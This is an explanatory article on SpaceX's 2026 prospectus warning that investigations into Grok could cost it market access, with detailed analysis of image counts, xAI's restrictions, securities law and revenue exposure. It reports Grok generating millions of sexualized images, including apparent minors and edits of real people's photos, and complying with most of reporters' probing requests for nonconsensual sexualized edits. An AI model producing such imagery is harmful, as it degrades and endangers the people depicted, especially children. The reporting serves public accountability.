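# SpaceX's 2026 warning to investors that investigations of Grok could cost it access to markets

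## Grok, X, xAI and the sexualized images of early 2026

In April 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, warned prospective investors that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations of its artificial intelligence business. Many of those investigations concerned Grok, a chatbot and image generator that had produced sexualized pictures of real people, including children, around the turn of the year.

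Reuters made SpaceX's warning public in *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), after its reporters read a draft of the company's S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. An S-1 includes a prospectus, which describes the business and the offer to possible buyers, and risk factors, which tell investors what could harm the company.

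### Who owns what

Grok comes from xAI, an AI company that Musk founded in 2023. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owned. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, a few weeks after the worst of the image episode. Several governments were already investigating by then. SpaceX has since renamed the business SpaceXAI, though many journalists still call it xAI.

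X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), based in Ireland, provides X to people in Britain and the European Union, while xAI provides Grok as a separate app and website ("standalone Grok"). A regulator's order about one therefore does not necessarily cover the other. Reuters could not establish whether regulators might bar SpaceX as a whole from a market or only xAI.

### How Grok came to edit strangers' photographs

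Grok has its own account on X, which replies publicly to anyone who mentions it in a post and has been able to reply with images since 2024. Complaints that people were using it to undress women in photographs go back to May 2025. That August, a group of civil society organizations warned in a letter of the kind of misuse that followed. One signatory, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog The Midas Project, later told Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) that the image generator had been "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized."

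In late December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering images already on the platform. According to Fortune (2026), Grok apparently began fulfilling large numbers of requests to modify pictures that other people had posted. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result in the same thread, where anyone, including the person pictured, could see it.

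Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that studies algorithms, measured how often people called on Grok under other people's posts. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than whoever wrote the original post. These shares cover all mentions, including ordinary questions, but at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

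Software that undresses people in photographs had existed for years, mostly on niche websites and in Telegram channels, and it usually took some effort or money to use. On X it was free and had an audience, which Musk enlarged on 31 December by posting joke edits made with Grok. Grok's account published 311,762 images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting with them.

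Users of the standalone Grok app and website could upload a picture or type a description and receive the result without posting it anywhere, so outsiders saw much less of what it made than of what Grok's account posted on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the standalone service would produce full nudity and sexual acts, well beyond what the account was posting. The organization classed almost a tenth of about 800 items recovered from the service as photorealistic sexual imagery of people who looked very young.

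### Counting the images

The best-known figures, about 3 million sexualized images and 23,000 of children, come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over eleven days from 29 December. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, they classed 12,995 as sexualized and 101 as sexualized images of children. Applying those proportions, about 65% and 0.5%, to all 4.6 million images gives the two totals.

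Sampling error hardly matters for the first number. It matters more for the second, which is based on a count of only 101, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition is the bigger issue. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that "sexualized" included anyone shown photorealistically in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids. CCDH did not look at the requests behind the images, so its total mixes edits of real photographs with pictures of people who do not exist. An AI tool sorted the images, though a CCDH spokesperson in SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed", which probably means that people checked the tool's work.

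The New York Times estimated a lower figure using a different method. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) took the total of 4.4 million images for 31 December to 8 January from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They then ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% passed both filters, which gives 1.8 million images when applied to the total.

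The Times's figure of 41% is lower than CCDH's 65% mostly because the Times counted only women. Bouchaud's study also used 20,000 images, but from 25 December to 1 January, the start of the surge, and used Google's Gemini model to describe each one. Some 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of the images, close to the Times's share. CCDH's broader definition and the Times's deliberately cautious estimate would account for much of the remaining difference.

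Gemini classified 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but that includes fully clothed people. Bouchaud inspected this subset by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH's share was about three times as high, but it covered a slightly later period and used a different definition. Both shares depend on how old people look in synthetic images.

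Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the other five leading websites for such material averaged 79. One day cannot represent a month, but Oh's rate equals about 160,000 images a day, and the Times's total equals 200,000 a day. That is good agreement for counts made by different people with different tools. Oh's main contribution is the comparison with other websites, which suggests that X had become a larger public source of this material than the sites built for it.

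In the smallest of the counts, Reuters reviewed the public requests made to Grok in a single ten-minute period on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put people in photographs into bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Ten minutes is too short a period to estimate the scale of the problem, and Reuters gave no estimate. Unlike the larger counts, though, its review showed that these were edits of photographs, mostly of young women, and how often Grok complied. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so anyone collecting posts days later may have missed some of the evidence.

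Together, the counts firmly support the claim that Grok posted millions of sexualized images in under two weeks. They do not quite support the stronger claim that millions of these images were *nonconsensual*, because nobody has separated the real subjects from the invented ones across the whole set. That claim is common in later coverage, such as *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), and it may well be true, given how many users were replying to strangers. None of the totals include standalone Grok.

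### What xAI changed

At first xAI answered the press with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies." Musk held users responsible and said they would face the same consequences for making illegal content with Grok as for uploading it.

The first restriction came on 9 January, when Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. X had previously offered this for free with daily limits. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone app still made images for free. X's "Edit image" button also remained available to everyone. The number of images still fell considerably.

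On 14 January Musk wrote that he was not aware of any naked underage images made by Grok: "Literally zero." His statement covered only nakedness, while CCDH's 23,000 images showed children in sexualized ways, which includes swimwear and underwear. There was already evidence against even this narrow claim. A week earlier the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds and reports child sexual abuse material, had said that its researchers saw topless images of girls on a dark web forum. Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) attributes the link to Grok to the forum's users, who could have been wrong or boasting. In July xAI itself sued a user whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, which is harder to reconcile with Musk's claim.

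Later on 14 January X announced broader restrictions. Grok's X account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" for any user, paying or not. X also promised to geoblock such edits, disabling them for users in places where the law forbids them. Reporters found gaps within days. Huo (2026), for the US radio network NPR, reported that paying users in some parts of the world could still undress people in images through private chats with Grok on X, and that standalone Grok had no restrictions. Liz Landers of the broadcaster PBS also found that the separate app was still generating explicit images.

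xAI turned to the standalone service later. By 19 March it had limited Grok's image feature, called Imagine, to paying subscribers on both the app and the website. A paywall cuts volume and ties each image to somebody's payment details. It does not stop a subscriber from making the image.

### Whether the curbs worked

The restrictions largely worked on the public side of X. AI Forensics repeated its measurement for 13 and 14 January and found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to under 10%. The timing doesn't quite fit xAI's account, because most of that window came before the announcement on the 14th. The paywall, or some change that xAI had not announced, must have caused much of the drop. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account afterwards mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece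 swimsuits.

Grok still produced sexualized images out of public view. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave it photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, using made-up scenarios in which the subject had not consented. The Irish Examiner published the results in February in *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had told Grok that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that the images would be used to degrade the person.

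The first round overlapped with the announcement, so the new safeguards may not have taken effect by then. They had had more time to do so by the second round, on 27 and 28 January, but Grok still complied with 29 of 43 prompts. The drop from 82% in the first round to 67% in the second is too small, with samples of this size, to show an improvement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or near-identical request, so not all image generators had this problem. Grok also complied with requests from at least one reporter based in London, although making such images can be a crime in Britain and X had promised to geoblock them in places where they are illegal.

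The reporters did not ask for nudity or sexual acts, and they chose their prompts to probe for failures, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users got such images. A reporter for The Verge found in a smaller trial that Grok would still undress a man in photographs. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that this worked in the app, on the website and in Grok's chat window on X.

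In April, NBC News found that Grok had resumed or never stopped generating sexualized images in public, including some of actors and pop stars. Reuters mentioned this finding a week later in its report on SpaceX's warning. X told NBC that it prohibits users from generating nonconsensual explicit deepfakes and from using its tools to undress real people, but a rule for users doesn't mean that Grok refuses such requests.

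In June the magazine Wired found sexualized deepfakes of famous women on Grok's own website. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, the images and videos disappeared after the magazine asked about them, and X took down the posts that linked to them. A company can tighten its generator and still fail to remove old output, and here the removal seems to have begun only after a journalist asked.

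The results of the newest test, from October, were slightly better. The Guardian asked several chatbots to remove religious head coverings and other clothes from portraits (Tech Times UK, *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked*, 2026). Grok removed a hijab but declined to remove a dress. It then offered a "less explicit version" of the edit it had just refused (SmarterArticles, *Unveiled by a Prompt*, 2026). The woman in the picture was AI-generated, so the exchange shows little about how Grok would have treated a photograph of a real person.

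X restated its position in November, after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over the images. Harrison Dupré quotes the company as saying that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse Grok Imagine earlier in the year, and that it had promptly tightened protections "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people." This wording is narrower than the January promise, which had covered images of real people in bikinis. Much of what Grok posted at the height of the episode would fall outside it because the images were not explicit.

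## What SpaceX told investors in April 2026

The warning that Reuters reported on 23 April 2026 comes from one long risk factor in the draft of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It covers the laws that apply to SpaceX's AI products, to X and to Starlink, its satellite internet service. Reuters quoted a few phrases from the draft, which has since become public. The full sentences are broader and vaguer than those phrases suggest.

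### The wording

SpaceX began with a general statement that regulators in many countries were "actively investigating and making inquiries" about social media and AI. It listed the subjects as harmful or illegal content, recommendations, advertising and consumer protection. At the end of the same sentence, SpaceX added that such inquiries had led to proceedings against it and might do so again.

SpaceX then addressed Grok, disclosing that regulators and law enforcement authorities in the United States and abroad had contacted it about "allegations that our AI products were used to create nonconsensual explicit images" or sexualized content representing children. SpaceX acknowledged the inquiries without admitting the alleged conduct, and by writing "were used" it attributed that conduct to users, as Musk had done in January. Much of what Grok posted on X was not explicit, so it can only fall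 under the words "and similar matters" at the end of SpaceX's sentence. SpaceX also disclosed that it was defending lawsuits over the same allegations, including proposed class actions.

SpaceX gave "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past" as a parenthetical example of the "regulatory sanctions" that the inquiries could bring. The same list includes further investigations, lawsuits, liability and bad publicity. SpaceX wrote that the inquiries "could" expose it to these consequences and that any of them "would" adversely affect its business, but it did not estimate the likelihood or size of the harm.

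Reuters opened its report by tying the possible loss of markets to the investigations of sexually abusive imagery. SpaceX's sentence also covers inquiries "related to the X platform," which may have nothing to do with images. SpaceX's statement about the past is just as broad, since it names no country. Reuters gave the example of Brazil, which blocked X in 2024 after the company refused to comply with a judge's order. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok itself in January 2026. Any of these blocks would make SpaceX's statement true, but only the blocks of Grok concerned sexualized images.

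Reuters cited the inquiry that the Irish Data Protection Commission opened in February into Grok's use of Europeans' personal data on X. SpaceX gave a second example on a different subject, a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. The longer list of places with open investigations (Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and France) came from Reuters, not SpaceX. In the same risk factor, SpaceX mentioned Britain's Online Safety Act, but only as a law with risk mitigation and age-related requirements. It did not say that Ofcom, the British regulator, had been investigating X under that law since January, or mention the European Commission's investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

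In a passage on European law that Reuters did not quote, SpaceX wrote that the Digital Services Act and similar rules could require it to "restrict certain features or jurisdictions," and that data protection law could limit its ability to offer some products in some places. In such cases, the company would withdraw all or part of a service because the law made it too costly or risky to continue, even if no government had blocked it. For an investor interested in Europe, this passage matters more than the parenthesis because it concerns particular European laws.

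### Which company could lose access

The draft does not make clear whether regulators might shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI, which Reuters also left open. SpaceX defined "we" and "us" as the parent company and its consolidated subsidiaries, so a sanction against "us" could mean a block on one chatbot or the exclusion of the whole group.

The context favors the narrower meaning, because the sentence concerns inquiries about Grok and X. SpaceX dealt with Starlink's access to foreign markets mainly in a separate risk factor about communications licenses, where it warned that it could lose its authorization to operate in a region if it broke local law. A regulator that objects to Grok's pictures would ordinarily have no power over a satellite license.

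However, governments do not always treat Musk's companies separately. During the 2024 dispute over X, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge froze Starlink's accounts in the country to secure payment of X's fines, even though SpaceX did not own X then. SpaceX now owns X, which makes such a step easier to justify. A ban on SpaceX over Grok's images still looks unlikely, and nothing in the draft indicates that SpaceX expected one.

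### A confidential draft

SpaceX submitted the draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 30 March 2026, according to the cover. Many accounts give 1 April instead, because Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026) and other reports revealed the filing that day.

Companies may submit such drafts privately under a procedure that Congress created in the JOBS Act of 2012. It was originally for smaller companies, but the SEC's staff opened it to companies of any size in 2017. The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) explains that the procedure is meant to let companies delay or abandon an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public, without having published sensitive information about it. A company must still publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting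 the offer to investors at a roadshow.

SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the warning. They may have had a legal reason for saying little, because US law restricts what a company can say outside its prospectus ahead of an offering. The restriction is meant to stop companies from stirring up demand before investors have the full document.

*Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) found that the SEC sent SpaceX its first comments on 24 April, the day after Reuters's report. There were 56, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 offerings. SpaceX dated its second draft 7 May. The wording that Reuters saw was SpaceX's own, then, written before the SEC's staff had asked for any changes. SpaceX revised some of its risk factors in response to the comments, but *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the phrase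 about losing markets remained in the public version in May.

### What the law asks of a risk factor

In 1964, the SEC first advised sellers of speculative securities to summarize their main risks, and in 1982 it required this for all offerings, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The current rule is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose in their filings. It requires a company to describe the material factors that make buying its shares "speculative or risky," according to the text in The National Law Review. The company must also explain concisely how each risk affects it. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must provide a summary of no more than two pages, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule.

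Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A company may therefore have to warn investors of an improbable event because it would be very expensive. SpaceX's warning that it could lose access to markets does not imply that it thought the loss was likely.

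Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 backs the rule by letting people who bought the shares sue if a registration statement, when it takes effect, contains a false statement of material fact or leaves out a material fact that the law requires or that readers need in order not to be misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages depend broadly on how far the shares have fallen below what the buyer paid, up to the offering price. A draft never takes effect, so the March text could not itself give rise to a Section 11 claim, but SpaceX's lawyers were preparing a document that could.

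Since 1995, a statutory safe harbor has protected forward-looking statements, such as forecasts, by companies already on the stock market if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so SpaceX had to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution," under which a forecast is not misleading if the document adequately warns about it. Courts have generally wanted those warnings to be specific. Neither protection covers false statements about past events.

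It is less certain how much force Section 11 would have against SpaceX in practice. Before the offering, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in their *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, objected on behalf of large public pension funds to reported plans for mandatory arbitration of shareholder claims. Arbitration would move disputes out of open court and could make it harder for shareholders to sue as a group. The SEC had stopped resisting such provisions in September 2025. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, forbids them for federal securities claims, but SpaceX is a Texas corporation. According to lawyers and analysts cited in The Jerusalem Post (2026), Texas law would let the company ban many lawsuits. Arbitration would not change what SpaceX had to disclose, but it might reduce what the company would have to pay if its disclosures were wrong.

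### Risks that had already happened

A warning that something "could" happen suggests that it hasn't happened yet. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has twice let shareholders sue companies over such warnings.

One case concerned Alphabet, Google's parent company. In early 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. According to shareholders who sued, an internal memo warned executives that disclosure would bring regulatory scrutiny. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors, which described security failures as a possibility, had not materially changed. The court ruled in 2021 that the shareholders' claims over these reports could proceed, because a warning that something might happen can mislead if it has already happened.

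The case against Facebook went further. The company's annual report for 2016 warned that improper access to users' data could damage its reputation and business. Shareholders argued that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. Facebook replied that, as far as it knew, the misuse had not yet harmed its business. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled by two votes to one that the claim could proceed, because the event Facebook had described as a possibility had already occurred, whether or not the damage had followed.

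Facebook appealed. The Supreme Court heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed it later that month, saying only that it should not have taken the case. The dismissal set no national rule and left the Ninth Circuit's decision in force.

Neither ruling strictly governs SpaceX's prospectus. Both cases concerned regular reports by listed companies, and the shareholders sued under a general antifraud rule that requires proof of intent or recklessness. Federal courts in Texas are bound by a different appeals court. But the reasoning applies easily to Section 11, which also covers misleading statements and doesn't require proof of intent. SpaceX has large operations in California, where a shareholder might try to sue, so a careful lawyer would draft the prospectus to satisfy the strictest court that might hear a case.

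This explains the words "which has occurred in the past." By March 2026 governments had blocked both X and Grok. If SpaceX had written only that it could lose access to certain markets, its warning would have had the same weakness as Alphabet's and Facebook's. The six extra words fix that but reveal little, since they leave out which product was blocked, where, for how long and with what effect on revenue.

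At the start of its risk factors, SpaceX said it mentioned past events "by way of example only," and that readers should not take them as a sign of whether other risks had occurred or how likely any were. This general disclaimer would probably do little to excuse a specific passage that misled people, but it does mean that the mention of past blocks should not be read as SpaceX's forecast of new ones.

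### Legal protection or real information

The warning can be read as routine. Reuters noted that risk factors help protect companies from liability and that a company does not necessarily expect the outcomes it lists. SEC Chair Paul Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" in a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*. He recalled that when the SEC extended the requirement to annual reports in 2005, the commissioners had expected two or three pages on what worried management most. According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), lawyers recommend exhaustive lists so that nobody can later claim the company failed to warn them.

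Much in SpaceX's draft supports this. The company also warned about war, pandemics, sabotage and solar flares. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), published two days before the story about Grok, found similar caution about data centers in orbit and settlements on the moon and Mars. Musk was promoting both with much more confidence in public. Even the reference to the past is a stock expression. SpaceX used versions of it for delays to its Starship rocket, restrictions imposed by the US aviation regulator, and rivals that had acquired radio spectrum to keep SpaceX out of markets.

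Whenever SpaceX wrote that something had happened before, even in a stock expression, it made a factual claim that buyers of the shares could check and sue over. The passage about Grok also contains details that most companies could not copy into their own filings: law enforcement inquiries about sexualized images of children, a named Irish regulator and a month. These details are closer to what Item 105 is meant to produce than the sentence about agencies around the world.

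Atkins suggested protecting companies from liability for failing to warn about publicized events that are likely to affect most companies. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports a similar safe harbor. Under such a rule, SpaceX could have left out its warning about pandemics and probably much of its general discussion of AI legislation, but not the inquiries into Grok, which affect very few companies.

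A different proposal, from the stock exchange operator Nasdaq, would have deprived readers of more information. According to Bloomberg's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, Nasdaq wants the rules to define risk factors as purely forward-looking. That could weaken the reasoning in the Alphabet and Facebook cases, and the legal pressure on companies to admit that a risk has already come true. SpaceX might then have left out the six words that are its warning's only factual statement about lost markets. The SEC has not adopted either idea. Its November 2026 proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*, deals with executives' pay and would leave Item 105 unchanged.

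The blocks and the main investigations were already public, so investors who followed the news would have learned little from the draft except that SpaceX itself acknowledged the connection. In early January xAI had brushed off reporters' questions. Less than three months later its parent company told the SEC that it could lose access to markets because of inquiries into Grok, and that this had happened before. SpaceX faced liability for mistakes and had good reason to get the statement right, so the warning is credible evidence that the danger was more than theoretical, though not that a ban in Britain or the EU was likely. SpaceX gave no estimate, and its lawyers would have wanted the warning included even if the odds were low.

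Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, told the SEC that when many companies share a risk, investors benefit most from learning how a particular company is exposed and what it plans to do about it. SpaceX named Grok and X as the source of the risk in its warning, but did not disclose the countries where access was in doubt, how much revenue depended on them, or what it would do if a regulator ordered it to change Grok or leave.

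## The public prospectus, the money at stake and later reports

SpaceX published its registration statement on 20 May 2026, four weeks after Reuters reported on the draft. It still contained the warning about losing access to markets and the words "which has occurred in the past." SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) left the price and the number of shares blank. Two amendments followed in early June, and the passages on Grok are the same in both SpaceX's *S-1/A#1* and *S-1/A#2* (2026). SpaceX filed the second amendment nine days before its shares began trading.

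### "Spicy" and "Unhinged"

Reporters who read the public version highlighted a paragraph that coverage of the April draft had not mentioned. In it, SpaceX told investors that Grok had modes "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs," including a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. Both have fewer safety filters, according to the Wired article *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

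SpaceX said the modes were meant to give users more flexibility and control. It also said they carried "heightened risks," including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery," and that offering them could lead to "limitations on our ability to distribute or monetize our products in certain jurisdictions."

That amounts to a second warning about market access, but it attributes the risk to features that SpaceX designed and chose to sell, whereas the passage Reuters had quoted leaves the blame with users. SpaceX has now told investors in writing that these features make nonconsensual imagery more likely, so it would struggle to argue later, before a regulator or a jury, that the problem was unforeseeable.

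According to the same risk factor, new laws could require the company to "modify, restrict, or discontinue certain features (including less constrained modes)." SpaceX might therefore be able to stay in a country by dropping a mode there, which would cost much less than leaving. But dropping a mode would not have prevented what happened in January, when people mostly asked Grok for image edits in ordinary public replies on X. To satisfy a regulator, xAI would also have to control Grok's everyday image editing, and the paragraph on Spicy and Unhinged contains little about that.

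### The proceedings in the risk factor

SpaceX named the same Irish and American inquiries as in April and described the rest in general terms, such as "regulators and law enforcement authorities in the United States and internationally."

Britain's Online Safety Act again appears only as an example, alongside an Australian law that sets a minimum age for social media. SpaceX warned that such laws could lead to fines or to orders to "modify or cease existing business practices." The passage still doesn't mention Ofcom's open case against X. American companies normally describe pending disputes in a separate part of a filing, so the omission doesn't show that SpaceX hid the case.

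SpaceX also warned that Apple or Google could suspend or remove its apps for breaking their rules, including those on content. Removal from both stores would come close to a ban for a product that people use on their phones, and Apple and Google could do it without a court order or government action.

### The summary for European investors

SpaceX sold some of its shares directly to individuals in Germany, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. It wrote a separate document for them, the *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, which the German financial regulator BaFin approved on 5 June. The prospectus opens with a summary that includes the key risks "specific to the issuer."

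Regulation of "our AI products and X platform" is fourth in that list, after delays to the Starship rocket, approvals for launches, and licenses for satellite communications. Regulation of Starlink is fifth.

The warning's inclusion on the list matters more than its exact position, since SpaceX used the same order in its American filing. The S-1 has 38 pages of risk factors, and this was one of those that SpaceX carried over into a summary of a few pages.

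The European summary's wording shortens the heading in the S-1, leaving out its list of more than a dozen subjects of regulation, from privacy to export controls. Both warn that SpaceX might have to change its products, pay penalties, spend more, or lose users and customers. Neither mentions Grok, sexualized images or the loss of a market. The text under the S-1 heading covers all three, but a German buyer who read only the summary would not have learned that any government had blocked Grok or X.

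The omission probably has no legal consequences. Under the European rules SpaceX described in the prospectus, a company is liable for its summary only if the summary misleads or lacks key information when read with the rest of the prospectus. "Loss of customers" and "other harm" are also broad enough to include a ban. Still, it is odd that the summary, the shortest and most readable account of the risks, left out the one concrete fact about lost markets when it was written for investors in Europe, where several of the most important investigations were under way.

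### The reserve for lawsuits

Wired reported that SpaceX had set aside $530 million as of December 2025 for potential litigation losses, "some of which could stem from" complaints about Grok's sexualized images. The figure covers litigation across the whole company, not only the Grok complaints.

The date suggests that Grok's images accounted for only a small part of the reserve, because the surge had barely begun by the end of December. When accountants close a year's books, they consider later events mainly for what they reveal about the company's position at the year's end. SpaceX had also recast its past accounts to include xAI and X, so the reserve could cover older disputes that X brought with it.

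The total was lower, at $354 million, in SpaceX's first quarterly report, published on 4 August, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). If the two numbers measure the same thing, the reserve fell by a third in about half a year. SpaceX may have paid or settled some claims, or it may have lowered its estimates, but neither would mean that the cases over Grok had become less dangerous.

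SpaceX said the $354 million covers losses "that are probable and reasonably estimable," which is the usual accounting test for recording a loss. A large fine from an unfinished investigation would normally fail that test, because it is either not yet probable or can't yet be reasonably estimated. Litigation reserves also exclude the sales a company would lose if a government blocked its product.

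### How much revenue depends on Grok and X

In 2025 SpaceX had revenue of $18.674 billion and a net loss of $4.937 billion. Its AI segment brought in $3.2 billion, about 17% of the total, and had an operating loss of more than $6.3 billion, according to Wired. Without that loss, SpaceX would have had an operating profit of roughly $3.7 billion instead of an operating loss of $2.6 billion.

Besides Grok, the segment includes X and the leasing of computing power to other companies, which has become its largest part. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, agreed to pay $15 billion a year for access to SpaceX's data centers, almost five times what the whole segment earned in 2025. Those payments do not depend on Grok's availability in Britain.

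The effect was already visible in the second quarter of 2026, when SiliconANGLE reported AI revenue of $2.56 billion, of which $1.6 billion came from new cloud services agreements. The remaining $960 million or so included advertising on X and subscriptions to X and Grok. SpaceX's total revenue for the quarter was $7.8 billion, according to Fortune (2026). So if every country had blocked both Grok and X, SpaceX would have lost at most about an eighth of its revenue. Losing a tenth of that business would have reduced total revenue by a little over 1%.

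Growth since then has probably made the share smaller. AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, almost three times the second-quarter figure. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributed the rise to computing leases and the purchase of the coding tool Cursor as well as to Grok.

A ban on Grok alone in any one country would cost SpaceX very little in subscriptions. By SpaceX's count, X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users at the end of March, of whom 117 million used Grok's AI features. Only 6.3 million people had paid subscriptions, 4.4 million to X and 1.9 million to Grok. If all 1.9 million Grok subscribers paid $10 a month, the price of the cheapest American plan, they would bring in $228 million a year, just over 1% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. This is a rough estimate, because some subscribers have more expensive plans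 and prices vary between countries.

Advertising on X probably matters more. Ad sales fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026, when Grok's images were in the news. SpaceX called the drop temporary and blamed an overhaul of its advertising tools. It also listed "advertiser backlash" among the risks of Grok's less restrained modes. The timing suggests a link, but there is no direct evidence that the images drove advertisers away.

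There are at least three reasons to think that current revenue understates what SpaceX could lose. One is the share price. *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, noted that in April the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.75 trillion. That is more than 90 times its 2025 revenue, so investors were paying mainly for future growth, and a product that cannot be sold in large, rich markets has less room to grow.

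Another is data. SpaceX promotes Grok's access to about 350 million daily posts on X as an advantage over its rivals. If a large market blocked X, Grok would lose part of that supply everywhere. (The advantage may be smaller than it sounds, since SpaceX's definition of "daily posts" includes Grok's own responses and can include other posts written by AI.)

SpaceX also said that governments increasingly calculate fines from a company's worldwide revenue. In 2025 the group's revenue was almost six times that of the AI segment, so a fine based on the group's revenue could be much larger. The data center leases make SpaceX less dependent on Grok's users, but they also raise the revenue from which a regulator might calculate a fine.

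All these figures are worldwide totals. They don't show how much of the advertising or how many of the subscribers are in Britain or the EU, so they can't be used to estimate what a British or EU ban would cost. They also don't separate use of Grok inside X from use of the standalone app and website, and a regulator may have power over one but not the other.

Excluding all of SpaceX from a market, a possibility that the wording of the April draft had left open, would hurt the company far more than an order against Grok. Starlink had about 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries and other markets at the end of March. In 2025 the segment that includes Starlink had adjusted earnings of $7.2 billion, before depreciation, share-based pay and certain other costs. That was more than the $6.6 billion for the entire group, because the AI segment lost $1.2 billion on the same measure. Nothing suggests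 that a European government was considering excluding the whole company, but investors had good reason to want clearer wording.

### The flotation and its critics

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June. According to MarketBeat's *SpaceX (SPCX) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026), the company sold 555,555,555 of them at $135 each, which comes to $75 billion. SpaceX had told European investors a week earlier to expect that price, so the investigations did not force it to accept less.

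Buyers also got very little influence over Grok, because SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 83.6% of the votes after the sale. Shareholders who wanted the company to drop Spicy mode or settle with a regulator sooner could not outvote him, though they could sell their shares or perhaps sue.

Wired reported that, in the week SpaceX published its S-1, several nonprofits cautioned that people who bought the shares might bear the cost of xAI's weak safety record. Of the public objections to the flotation, this was the closest in subject to SpaceX's warning about losing access to markets.

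Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked the SEC to delay the sale until investor protections were in place, but the sale went ahead. Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks* reports that she saw "troubling gaps" in the company's books and called the offering's risk "unique and precedent-setting."

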